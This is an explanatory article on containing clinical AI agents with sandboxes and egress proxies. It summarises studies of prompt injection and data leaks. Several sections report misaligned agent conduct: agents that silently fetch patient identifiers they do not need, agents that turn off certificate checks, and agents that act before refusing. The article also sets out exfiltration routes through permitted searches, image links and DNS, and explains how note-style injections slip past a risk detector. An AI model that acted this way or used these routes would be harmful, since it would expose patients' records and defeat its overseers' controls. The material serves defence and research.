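# Sandboxing and egress control for AI agents that read clinical data

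## What the agent does and what a sandbox and an egress proxy control

Sandboxing and egress control are two ways to limit what an AI agent can do with the data it reads. An agent here is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as reading a record, fetching a web page or running code. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Egress is traffic leaving the sandbox. All of it must pass through a server called an egress proxy, which allows, changes, logs or refuses each request. Both techniques are much older than language models. They matter for clinical agents because a patient's chart contains protected health information (PHI), which is health information about identifiable people that is covered by the US law HIPAA. An agent that can read the chart and reach the internet can send PHI to outside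 systems.

A physician might ask a hospital agent whether a patient's potassium has risen since the start of a new blood-pressure drug, and whether anyone has published similar cases. To answer, the agent reads the chart, searches the web for literature, and writes a short Python program that fits a trend to the laboratory values. Research systems already do each of these things. Agents in the *PhysicianBench* (2026) test environment fetch laboratory results, medication orders and clinical notes through FHIR, the standard interface for exchanging health data. *AgentEHR* (2026) combines patient database queries with a tool that searches medical literature and guidelines. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes EHRAgent, which writes and debugs its own code to answer questions that span several tables of records.

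*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The runtime, which is the software around the model, sends the model its standing instructions and the physician's question. The model responds with a tool call, such as a request for all potassium values since March. The runtime carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which picks the next call. Everything the agent reads, including a referral letter from another clinic, a message the patient typed into the portal or a web page about potassium, therefore joins the physician's question in the text the model uses to decide what to do next.

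### How records can leave

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Simon Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that make data theft possible when an agent combines them: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Models follow instructions in any text they receive and cannot reliably tell the operator's words from a stranger's. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for this problem, in which a model treats text in a record, file or web page as an instruction. Almost any external request can carry data out in its address, including a call to a web service, an image that loads from a remote server or a link that the user clicks.

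The hospital agent is designed to read private data, take in untrusted content and send data out. Removing any one of these capabilities would stop the theft, but the agent needs the chart to do its job, and the chart contains text from outsiders, so even an agent with no web access reads untrusted content. The remaining option is to restrict its ability to send data out. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, comes to the same view for agents in general, that this is by far the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making the system much less useful.

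The trifecta describes an outside attacker, which is only one cause of leaks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also lists malicious or careless misuse by the user, and harmful actions the model takes without being asked. In a February 2026 phishing exercise, an Anthropic researcher sent a colleague a prompt that looked like routine task instructions but included a step that sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude, Anthropic's model, completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the legitimate user, so a filter that looks for hostile text in documents would have missed it. A resident who pastes a malicious prompt from a helpful-looking email into the hospital agent would create the same risk.

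An agent can also leak private data through its own choices, which is harder to picture because nothing goes visibly wrong. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) built 1,001 research tasks, most of which chain questions about a company's private documents with questions about public web pages. A second model saw only the agent's web searches and tried to infer what the private documents contained. The agents leaked frequently even though nobody had planted hostile text, sometimes through searches that look harmless individually. For example, two queries about a grocer's traffic growth in 2020, followed by a query containing the figure 15%, reveal the growth rate. A clinical agent could reveal private information about a patient in the same way by searching for a rare enzyme deficiency, a drug reaction in pregnancy and specialist clinics near a small town. The documents were synthetic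 and corporate, and the observer saw every query, so the leak rates do not transfer to a hospital, but the mechanism does. It needs only two of Willison's three capabilities, access to private data and a way to send it out, so even a perfect filter for hostile text would not stop it.

The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) lists intermediate results, stored memory and messages to other agents as places, besides web searches, where data can escape before the agent gives a final answer.

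### The sandbox

The Python program that fits the potassium trend needs a file of laboratory values, a few libraries and somewhere to write its answer. A sandbox first limits the program's view of the file system to those things. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment describes how to mount input folders read-only and give the agent scratch space in memory that is erased when the container stops. It also warns that a read-only folder can still expose passwords in stray configuration files, so the operator has to remove them before mounting the folder.

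The next control is system-call filtering. To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A filter blocks the calls that the program doesn't need. But according to the documentation of the open-source sandbox gVisor, the same kernel both enforces the filter and handles the calls that get through, which leaves the program "only one system call away from host compromise." A tight filter also has to fit one particular program. An agent keeps writing new programs, and a filter loose enough for all of them leaves most of the kernel exposed.

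A container gives a program its own view of the process list and the network, as well as of files. Containers on one machine still share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code out. gVisor adds a second kernel, written from scratch in Go, that handles the program's system calls. When a program requests its own process number, for example, gVisor looks it up in its own table without involving the host kernel. An attacker needs one flaw in gVisor and another in Linux to break out, and the two share no code. Programs can't use any kernel feature that gVisor's developers have not rewritten.

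A virtual machine boots its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware enforces the boundary. This is the strongest of the common options and uses the most resources. Still, Firecracker, a stripped-down system for running small virtual machines, starts one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, according to Anthropic's guide. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and small virtual machines can still be excessive for a Python call that lasts 50 milliseconds. This matters less for the hospital agent, which can open one sandbox per question and run every script in it. It should not keep that sandbox for the next patient. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, because a persistent one can carry material from one user's work into another's.

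Operators also need to know which parts of the agent the sandbox confines. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the built-in sandbox confines only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the file tools and the connectors to other services run directly on the host machine. To confine those too, an operator has to run the whole agent process in a container or virtual machine.

Even if the sandbox works perfectly, an attacker who controls the program inside it still has access to whatever the operator let in. For the hospital agent, that means the laboratory values, which the attacker can send anywhere if the network is open. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both network and file isolation, because an agent without network isolation can send out the files it is allowed to read, and one without file isolation can escape the sandbox and gain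 network access. It could escape, for instance, by changing the proxy's settings or a script that an unconfined program will run later. Both kinds of isolation must also cover every script and subprocess that the agent's commands start, or the agent can get around them by launching another program.

### The egress proxy

Setting the HTTP_PROXY environment variable to a proxy's address sends most of an agent's tools through the proxy, but any program can ignore the variable. The fetch function in Node.js ignores it by default, and any script can open its own connection directly. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, the engineer simedw therefore keeps the variable only for convenience and enforces use of the proxy at the network level.

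Making the proxy the sandbox's only way out takes simedw a few attempts. The first version puts the sandbox on an internal Docker network with no outside route and connects only the proxy to both sides. However, Docker still supplies a resolver for host names, the sandbox can reach other ports on the proxy and services on the host machine, and IPv6 traffic bypasses rules written for IPv4. The final version gives each run its own firewall rules, which allow traffic only to the proxy's address and port. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) achieves the same result by running each job in a Firecracker virtual machine with no network card. The virtual machine can talk only to the host, where the proxy listens. OpenShell, an agent runtime from NVIDIA, intercepts the agent's socket calls instead. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small process in the sandbox forwards each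 connection attempt to a supervisor in a separate container, which checks the policy, adds credentials and opens the real connection. An outer layer blocks every other network path in case the interception fails.

DNS, the system that turns host names into numeric addresses, sends each lookup towards servers that the domain's owner runs, so the name can carry data out even if no connection follows. Both simedw and Ghosh have the proxy make lookups instead of the sandbox. The proxy can then reject an allowed name that points to a private address, and connect to the exact address it checked, so that nobody can swap the address between the check and the connection. Ghosh's proxy refuses private addresses whatever the allowlist contains, and a hospital's record server will usually have one, so the agent needs another way to get the chart. Anthropic's guide describes a suitable one, a custom tool.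 The agent calls a "read chart" function, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request and returns the result.

The proxy also needs a default for destinations that no rule covers. Docker's *Network policies* describes an experimental version in which new sandboxes can reach the whole internet except private networks and the local machine. That default suits a programmer's laptop but not the hospital agent, because it blocks the hospital's own network and allows the rest of the internet. Docker also offers a setting that refuses every host the operator has not listed. Docker calls this setting "denylist mode" and the permissive one "allowlist mode," which reverses normal usage. Normally, an allowlist is a list of permitted destinations or operations, and the proxy refuses everything else.

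An allowlist of host names controls where traffic goes but does not check its content. TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses, hides everything from the proxy except the host name that the program supplies, and some programs can name a permitted host and reach a different one behind it. TLS inspection decrypts outgoing traffic at the proxy so that the proxy can read it. The proxy presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request, then encrypts it again and forwards it. The operator installs the proxy's certificate authority in the sandbox so that programs accept the substitute certificate. In simedw's experience, every programming language looks for certificates in a different place, and an agent that meets a certificate error quickly turns off certificate checking. Programs that accept only one particular certificate fail under inspection, so Docker exempts their hosts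 and its proxy cannot read that traffic. Docker's proxy decrypts other traffic by default, but its rules cover only domains and addresses.

Once the proxy inspects requests, the operator can write rules for individual operations. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs PubMed, the main index of medical literature, offers a programming interface with nine utilities. According to NCBI's *Entrez Programming Utilities Help* (2010), ESearch runs a text search, EFetch returns records, and EPost stores a list that the caller uploads. The hospital agent needs only the first two. All three share a host name, so a firewall or a plain domain filter cannot block EPost alone, but a proxy that reads the request can.

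A credential proxy sits outside the sandbox and adds passwords or keys to the agent's requests, so that the agent never holds them. The agent gets a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key on the way out. Ghosh's version does this only in one named header and only for the exact hosts that go with the key, and it blocks the placeholder if it appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read. A proxy that fills only headers won't work with every service. NCBI's optional key, for example, which raises the limit from three requests per second to ten, is sent as a parameter in the address. Hiding a key also doesn't limit the data it opens, so an agent that never sees the record server's password can still request every chart that the password opens. The operator has to restrict the credential itself, ideally to read-only access to one patient's records.

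The proxy logs each decision. Docker's log lists the host, the matching rule and the number of requests. In Ghosh's design, a separate signer that the agent cannot reach signs every record so that later tampering can be detected. Even so, logs may not reveal a theft. Anthropic's engineers point out that when hostile text has steered an agent into stealing data, the log shows a successful, authorized call. In a hospital the log is also sensitive, because a record of full web addresses includes the agent's search terms.

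### Two requests from the same agent

After the agent finds a high potassium value, its code requests a PubMed search for the drug's name and "hyperkalemia." The firewall lets the request out of the sandbox because its destination is the proxy, which then follows Ghosh's order of checks. The proxy finds NCBI's host on the allowlist, resolves the name outside the sandbox and confirms that the address is public. It submits the connection to the signer for approval, and the signer allows and records it. The proxy then connects to the address it checked and, before forwarding any data, compares the server name in the opening TLS message with the host in the request. An operator who has added inspection can also check that the operation is a search and that the search term contains a drug and a condition but does not identify a patient. A list of article numbers comes back by the same route, and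 the runtime adds it to the conversation.

Suppose a referral letter in the chart contains hidden instructions to send the laboratory file to an unfamiliar server, and the model follows them. The code first tries a direct connection, which fails because the sandbox has no route, and then tries the proxy. The host is not on the allowlist, so Ghosh's proxy does not look up its name, because the lookup itself would send out any data the code had put in the name. By default, it holds the connection for up to two minutes while a person on the host approves or rejects it. A hospital would do better with the stricter setting, which refuses immediately, because Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and staff on a busy ward are unlikely to be more careful. After a refusal, the agent receives an error, the attempt is logged and the laboratory file is not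 sent. However, the letter remains in the conversation, and the agent may next try a host that is on the allowlist.

### How little room a leak needs

A permitted search can carry data because, as NCBI documents, the search term is part of the web address. Suppose the proxy accepts addresses of up to 2,000 characters, and ignore the few dozen that the fixed part takes up. Letters, digits and two punctuation marks make 64 symbols, and a choice among 64 symbols is worth 6 bits:

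2,000 characters × 6 bits = 12,000 bits = 1,500 bytes

A name takes about 30 bytes and a birth date takes 10, which leaves 1,460 of 1,500 bytes. If each diagnosis code and its separator take 8 bytes, the remaining space can hold 182 diagnoses, far more than most patients will ever have.

A tighter cap on length would still let patient data out. NCBI advises callers to switch to another type of request when a search runs to more than several hundred characters, so a proxy could limit search terms to 300 characters and block few legitimate searches. But 300 characters can carry 225 bytes, enough for a name, a birth date and 23 diagnoses. The agent can also send many requests. At NCBI's ordinary limit of three per second, the longer addresses allowed under the looser cap would carry about 16 megabytes an hour.

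A proxy can instead inspect the content being sent, but patient data are harder to guard this way than passwords. Ghosh's proxy can look for a key in plain text, hexadecimal and several other encodings because it has the exact key to compare with. A chart has no such string to match, since the same diagnosis can appear as a code, a phrase or a paraphrase, and a rare combination of ordinary terms may identify the patient without a name.

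If an agent includes a patient's name in a PubMed search, the name reaches NCBI, which should not have it, but does not reach an attacker unless the attacker can see NCBI's traffic or logs. An allowlist with PubMed as its only outside host therefore protects strongly against attackers but only weakly against oversharing. Some services accept uploads to any customer's account, and allowing one of them removes the protection against attackers, who could have the agent upload data to their own account. The surest way to prevent oversharing in searches is to keep them inside the hospital. NCBI lets users download PubMed, and an agent that searches a local copy sends no search terms out. The hospital then has to keep the copy current, and the agent cannot use the rest of the web.

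### What a narrow purpose changes

A purpose-tuned agent is one whose developers have trained, instructed or equipped it for one kind of job, here work on clinical data. For egress, the narrowness of the job matters most. A coding agent needs package registries, code hosts and documentation sites, and some of these, such as GitHub, host material that anyone can post. The hospital agent needs only its chart tool, NCBI and a connection to the model, which receives the chart text however good the sandbox is. A security officer can check every entry in a list that short. simedw's proxy can narrow the list further, since each run presents a short-lived token that determines which hosts that run may reach. A run for a question that needs no literature could then have no access to outside search.

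Training and instructions affect what the agent tries to do, but not what it can reach. Pirch and colleagues note that the written guidance in agents' configuration files steers the model but doesn't enforce anything, and that later text can override it. Training works better, but Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Podala Narasimha concludes that "the model is not a security boundary" and designs every control assuming the attacker has already taken over the agent.

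That is the right assumption for deciding what the sandbox and the proxy must block, but training still matters because the model chooses the words inside a permitted search. Gurung and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a penalty for searches that revealed private information. The share of tasks with a leak fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, and accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Telling models to protect privacy had mixed effects. Training for task success alone made the leaks worse, so a hospital that tunes its agent only for clinical accuracy may make it leak more. Other controls are still needed even with the privacy penalty. If the 6.5% rate held at a hospital that gave its agent a thousand such questions a day, 65 of them would leak something, all through searches sent to hosts on the allowlist.

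## Experiments on clinical agents: hostile text and unneeded access to identifiers

The hospital agent in the potassium example reads text that outsiders wrote and has a tool that opens the chart. Two experiments from 2026 put clinical agents in that position, using synthetic patients. One tested a report-writing agent with hostile instructions planted in the material it reads. The other measured how often agents fetched names and social security numbers for questions that don't require them, with nothing planted in the records.

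### A report writer with hostile text in its inputs

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) attacked an application that turns the details of a hospital visit into a PDF report. For Covid-19 visits, the application also runs Covid-Net, an image classifier for chest X-rays, and looks up the diagnoses attached to similar X-rays in a reference collection.

The baseline workflow reproduces the application's original design, in which a single agent has every tool and sees all the data. The agent's prompt is built from client-side copies of the records, where the database's access rules no longer apply and the user can alter the text. The application also runs every request through one long conversation, so an instruction in one user's request can bring up another patient's report.

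The redesigned workflow splits the job among four agents. A router decides which agents and tools a report needs, without seeing patient data. A search agent finds the patient's records, an X-ray agent works without demographic details, and a writing agent produces the report. Each agent handles one call and keeps no conversation history. The server builds all the prompts, so users can no longer edit them. A policy file lists the tools each agent may call, and the application blocks and logs any other call. A detector screens the incoming request for injected instructions, and a final check looks for unauthorised tool calls before the application releases an agent's output. Kearns based these controls on the principles of TRiSM, the consultancy Gartner's framework for AI trust, risk and security management.

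Kearns wrote 20 attack scenarios for each of three routes into the prompt: the free-text fields of the hospital encounter, the metadata of the retrieved X-rays, and the network fields that the user's machine supplies. Five small, cheap models ran each scenario once per workflow: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. The redesigned server doesn't use the network fields in its prompts, so that route exists only in the baseline, which faced 300 attacks to the redesign's 200. An attack succeeded if the output moved away from the attack-free answer in the direction the hostile text was meant to push it.

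| Attacks | Trials per workflow | Success on baseline | Success on redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By route** | | | |
| Encounter fields | 100 | 42% | 25% |
| X-ray metadata | 100 | 31% | 10% |
| Network fields | 100 | 59% | Route removed |
| **By goal (encounter fields and X-ray metadata)** | | | |
| Change the Covid-19 result | 80 | 58.8% | 40.0% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
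| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

The redesign worked best against attacks that needed something beyond what writing the report required. Disclosure, tool misuse and replacement attacks together succeeded in 26 of 120 trials on the baseline and in 3 on the redesign. Seven attacks disclosed patient records on the baseline, and none did on the redesign. The three successful attacks on the redesign disclosed the agent's standing instructions, its list of tools or processing details.

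The tool-misuse trials give the clearest evidence that the redesign stopped attacks by blocking the model's actions, even though hostile text still steered the model. Seven of these attacks worked on the baseline and failed on the redesign. In six of the seven, the model still tried to make the injected call, and the policy file blocked it.

Patient data can leak by a route that bypasses any proxy placed around the agent. In two scenarios, the hostile text asked for a report containing an image whose web address carried patient data. On the baseline, three of the five models included the image when the text arrived through the network fields, but none did when it was in the X-ray metadata. If a doctor opens such a report in a program that loads remote images, the request comes from the doctor's computer, outside the agent's sandbox. The application can prevent this by stripping outside addresses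 from anything the agent writes.

Kearns changed everything at once, so most of the improvement can't be attributed to a particular control. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked on the baseline. The detector accounts for at most six of these and the policy file for another six. The other 31 could be due to the server-built prompts, the division of data, the final check or chance. Five attacks succeeded only on the redesign, which may also be due to chance because each scenario ran once. Kearns alone scored the outcomes, knowing which workflow had produced each one, and grouped the attacks by goal after seeing the results. Twenty attacks per model on each route are too few to rank the models, but every model was vulnerable to some attacks on every baseline route.

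With the extra security, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5% across 800 reports without attacks. An accurate report had to use the right tools, fill in every field and contain no invented content. The main drawback was delay, with median waits growing by 7 to 22 seconds for ordinary reports and by 5 to 72 seconds for Covid-19 reports. The cost per report rose by at most 20% for four of the models, and by 51% for GPT-4.1-nano on Covid-19 reports.

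### Why a false diagnosis gets through

Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the Covid-19 result or its stated probability. The redesign reduced the number of such attacks that succeeded through the X-ray metadata from 24 to 10 in 50 trials, but the number through the encounter fields only from 23 to 22 in 30. Kearns suggests that the writing agent receives retrieved notes only after the X-ray agent has reduced them to structured output, but reads the encounter fields directly, as material for the report. The application didn't log enough to confirm this.

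The writing agent is supposed to read the clinical notes and state a diagnosis, so these attacks need only a note that asserts a false one. They don't require a forbidden tool, an extra record or an outside host. The most persistent attacks claimed clinical authority. Two scenarios written in the style of a physician's note passed the detector and succeeded against every model in both workflows.

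The detector's formula helps to explain why. It converts the request, including the encounter's text fields, into a numerical vector and computes a risk score:

risk = 0.65 × similarity + 0.35 × anomaly + keywords

Similarity is the closest match to any of 55 known injection phrases. Anomaly measures the distance from typical harmless requests and reaches 1 at three times the usual distance. Keywords adds up to 0.6 for suspicious vocabulary. The detector rejects scores of 0.70 or more. If the anomaly scale is linear, a request at the usual distance scores about 0.33 on it, which adds 0.12 to the risk. Without suspicious keywords, the similarity then has to reach:

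(0.70 − 0.12) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.9

The detector rejected two of the 20 encounter-field scenarios, both generic commands telling the model to ignore its instructions. A sentence that reads like a doctor's note is unlikely to resemble such a stock command closely enough to be rejected. The detector never screened the retrieved metadata.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because harmful text need not contain a command. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to choose between a guideline excerpt and a copy with one harmful change. The models chose the altered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, when guessing would give 50%. They chose copies with an inserted command 43.8% of the time, and copies with a drug warning removed 61.7% of the time. Much of this was inattention, since the models picked whichever excerpt came first in 72.7%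 of decisions. They also had no tools and couldn't look anything up. Still, a filter that looks for commands would not have caught the removed drug warning, which was the change the models accepted most often.

Having several agents discuss a case doesn't reliably protect against misleading text in the record. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, added one misleading passage to exam-style patient records and counted how often a correct answer changed to the attacker's choice. With Qwen3.8-27B, the attacks succeeded in 28.7% of cases against a single agent and 26.8% against MDAgents, a system that can assemble a team of specialist agents. With Llama-3.3-70B, they succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against the single agent (52.2%). Every agent reads the same record, so one passage can sway most of the team.

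After a system had followed a planted passage, Sakib and colleagues separately asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported the passage, and the model rejected it in 84–89% of cases. They built a defence on this result. One model sorts the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgment bears on the system's answer, another model checks all the judgments against the findings alone. The defence deletes the unsupported ones and the system answers again. Attack success fell to 4–7%, though attackers who could rewrite their text up to five times after seeing the answer still succeeded in 27–35% of cases. The defence also deletes some good advice. When the researchers added a correct expert note, MDAgents with Qwen scored 98% without the defence and 93% with it. The defence does not check the findings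 themselves, so a forged laboratory value would pass.

Kearns proposes a simpler but untested remedy for the Covid-19 result. The application would write Covid-Net's output into the report after the language model has finished, so injected text could no longer overwrite the value. It would then compare the model's text with that output and flag any disagreement. This works only where a trusted component other than the language model produces the answer, which rules out much of what a clinical agent writes.

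The success of hostile text also depends on how it reaches the model. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested 13 open models, most of them from older families such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen-2.5. Hostile instructions led to seriously harmful answers in 64–99% of cases, depending on the model, when they were in the user's message, and in 2–64% when they were in retrieved documents. Both ranges are on the high side, because the researchers counted a case as harmful whenever the judging model returned an unreadable verdict. The most successful of Kearns's three routes, the network route, also let the attacker write into the request itself.

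Earlier studies found similar results but are dated. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) altered users' messages and obtained unsafe advice in 102 of 108 dialogues with lightweight models. In a small follow-up in October 2025, which used one scenario, they succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested data theft from a fictitious banking agent and found an average success rate of around 20%. Most models withheld passwords but leaked other personal details, so a model that protects obvious secrets may still leak an address or a diagnosis.

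### Fetching identifiers for questions that do not need them

Kearns looked for harm in what the agents produced, but an agent can also open data it doesn't need and then write an ordinary answer. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) set out to measure this in *Accessed, never disclosed*. They gave agents one tool for clinical information, one for laboratory results, and a PHI tool that returned direct identifiers such as the patient's name, birth date, social security number and address. Five of the nine tasks, including staging kidney disease and checking for drug interactions, needed only the clinical and laboratory tools. The other four, such as looking up a medical record number, needed the PHI tool.

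To trace the identifiers, the researchers replaced those of 100 synthetic patients with canaries, which are invented marker values in the same format. In each trial, the model first chose its tools and received their results, then wrote an answer with no further calls available. A program searched the answer for the canaries. The researchers counted a trial as silent access if the agent had called the PHI tool for a task that didn't need it and the program found no canaries in the answer. The search could miss a paraphrased identifier, so the rates of silent access are upper bounds.

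The agent's standing instructions set one of four policy levels:

- The adversarial level told the agent to gather all available information with every tool.
- The baseline level described an ordinary diagnostic assistant and set no limit.
- The plain-language level told the agent not to access direct identifiers unless strictly necessary.
- The strictest level was an institutional policy, informed by the HIPAA minimum necessary standard, that named the PHI tool as restricted.

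At every level, the PHI tool's own description also marked it as restricted.

The user's request came in seven framings. One was a plain request. The others added a claim to be a senior medical auditor, a demand for output in FHIR format, a supposed emergency, an instruction to ignore privacy constraints, an instruction to pull the full record first, or an unsupported claim that all tool calls had approval. Each full set came to 22,000 trials, 14,000 of them on the tasks that needed no identifiers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus ran the set in five wordings, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in one:

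(3 × 5 + 2) × 22,000 = 374,000 trials

The results below come from the original wording and the tasks that needed no identifiers. The first two columns of figures combine the three non-adversarial policy levels.

| Model | Unneeded PHI calls | Silent access | Silent access, strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
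| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the three models that made unneeded calls at substantial rates, an auditor who read only the final answers would have missed 43% to 52% of those calls. The extra data didn't noticeably improve the answers. For each model, answers with and without a PHI call differed by less than 0.14 on average on a four-point completeness scale, and no difference was statistically significant. The two models that scored the answers agreed only moderately, so a small benefit remains possible.

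The rates of 24.4%, 18.8% and 10.5% are averages over framings that the researchers chose, most of which were designed to provoke a call, so they do not predict rates on a ward. With a plain request, the three models made unneeded PHI calls in only 0.3–1.3% of trials at the non-adversarial levels. When the user claimed that the calls were approved, the rates were 43–76%. The higher rates should still worry a hospital, because a false claim of approval need not be malicious. A well-meant line in a shared prompt template, saying that compliance has cleared all tools, could have much the same effect on every request that uses the template.

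Stricter policies greatly reduced silent access but did not eliminate it. Under the strictest policy, it occurred only when users overrode the institution's rules by telling the agent to ignore them, asking for the full record first or claiming approval.

Claude Opus 4.8 made no unneeded PHI calls even at the adversarial level. GPT-5.5 made them in 20.9% of trials at that level, in 0.51% with no limit set, and in none under the two restrictive policies. However, under the plain-language policy, Claude Opus 4.8 omitted 15.4% of the PHI calls that the identifier tasks required. The two models ran only once, and reasoning settings differed between models, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that models vary widely.

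### A check before each tool call

Lee and colleagues then tested a separate check that decides whether each PHI call the agent proposes may run. They put 5,188 calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy through three versions of the check. Of these calls, 3,832 were needed and 1,356 were unneeded. In the first version, DeepSeek reviewed its own proposals, and in the second, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed them. The third was a fixed rule that allowed the PHI tool only for the four identifier tasks. None of the checks received the identifiers.

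| Who checks the call | Unneeded calls allowed | Needed calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.885% (12 calls) | 1.253% (48 calls) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.574% (22 calls) |
| Fixed rule by task | 0% | 0% |

Without a check, silent access occurred in 3.72% of trials on tasks that needed no identifiers. DeepSeek's self-review cut that to about 0.02%, and the other two checks cut it to zero. All 12 calls that DeepSeek wrongly allowed came from requests to ignore privacy constraints, so such requests sometimes influenced both the agent and its reviewer.

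These figures are close to a best case. The researchers gave the reviewing models the same criterion for necessity that they had used to label the tasks, and the fixed rule read the labels directly, so its perfect score follows from the design. Real requests don't come with labels. A physician may ask about kidney function and, in the same message, ask for the patient's phone number to make a follow-up call. The researchers based the labels on clinical guidelines and the tools' specifications, and no clinician reviewed them. They also tested wrongful blocking under only two framings, the plain request and the emergency, and did not let the agent retry after a refusal.

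The experiment applied pressure only through the user's request and did not test text injected into a record or web page, so its results can't show whether the check would hold against Kearns's attacks. The reviewing models read the user's request and the agent's reasoning, so hostile text that had already shaped the reasoning might also influence the review. A fixed rule avoids this risk because it doesn't use the request or the reasoning as input.

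The timing of the check matters whatever its form. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents in simulated workplaces across 14 domains. Agents built with two common toolkits, OpenAI Agents SDK and Google ADK, often carried out a harmful action before refusing it, probably because they issue several tool calls in one batch. If the call reads a patient's chart, a later refusal comes too late because the identifiers are already in the conversation.

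Lee and colleagues recommend leaving the PHI tool out of clinical-reasoning workflows when the hospital can classify the task in advance, which makes some of this checking unnecessary. They recommend keeping the model-based check for requests whose purpose has to be inferred from free text. They also recommend letting staff override a refusal with a logged reason, because people tend to look for a way around a hard block.

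### Limits on reading and limits on sending

Suppose the hospital agent fetches the patient's name and record number while checking whether her potassium is rising. The chart tool queries the record server inside the hospital, so the egress proxy never receives the request and can't block or log it. The identifiers then go to the model over a connection the proxy has to allow.

Once the name is in the conversation, any permitted request can carry it, even a short PubMed search. If the agent never fetched the name, neither hostile text nor a mistake by the agent can put it in a search. Limiting what the agent reads therefore shrinks every later leak, including leaks through hosts on the allowlist, where the proxy is weakest. Kearns's X-ray agent was protected in the same way, because it could not disclose demographic details it never received.

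Limits on reading are harder to apply in practice than in the experiment, because the synthetic tools kept identifiers apart from clinical data, while real notes mix them. A referral letter may give the patient's name in its first line, and an agent that needs the letter gets the name too, unless the chart tool removes it first. The agent also has to read diagnoses and laboratory values, which can themselves identify a patient, and limits on reading can't protect data that the task requires. To protect those data, the hospital depends on the proxy and on how little can leave through the permitted hosts.

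The two kinds of limit also need separate records. The proxy's log shows where traffic went, and the final answer shows what the agent wrote, but the hospital can't tell from either whether the agent opened an identifier it didn't need. To find out, the hospital has to log each tool call together with the task the call was meant to serve.

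## Nine agents at a healthcare technology company

Kearns and Lee et al. tested their agents on synthetic patients. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents that a healthcare technology company runs in production. The company's subsidiaries supply hospital networks with clinical AI, software that drafts notes from conversations, and patient communication systems. The agents use OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to a shell, files, stored memory and messaging channels. They run on virtual machines in Google's cloud and reach Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Maiti mentions research and development agents, operations agents and a security audit agent, but none that reads charts for a clinician. The case is relevant because its design combines most of the controls a hospital would want.

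Saikat Maiti is Vice President of Trust at Commure, a healthcare technology company, and the founder and chief executive of nFactor Technologies. Maiti doesn't name the company that runs the fleet and reports no outside assessment of the design. The best check on the claims is therefore the paper's own dates, tables and configuration lists, which show that most of the architecture was still a plan in March 2026.

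### Six risks and the study behind them

Maiti sorts the risks into six kinds:

- **Credential exposure:** passwords and keys sit in files that other programs on the machine can read.
- **Execution abuse:** someone steers the agent into running harmful commands.
- **Network exfiltration:** the agent sends data to an outside address by web request, email or message.
- **Prompt integrity:** hostile text or a false identity changes what the agent does.
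- **Database access:** an agent with broad query rights returns patient records to the wrong person.
- **Configuration drift:** machines that should match diverge, so a fix reaches some and misses others.

Maiti rates prompt integrity as a high risk, drift as medium and the other four as critical, and links each to provisions of the HIPAA Security Rule. The evidence for credential exposure and drift comes from the company's own fleet. The rest comes from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted shells, then invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks.

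One researcher, who had no authority over the agent, claimed to be running out of time and obtained a list of 124 emails and then the contents of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number but later returned the whole email that contained it. A researcher took over a third agent by copying its owner's display name and opening a new private channel.

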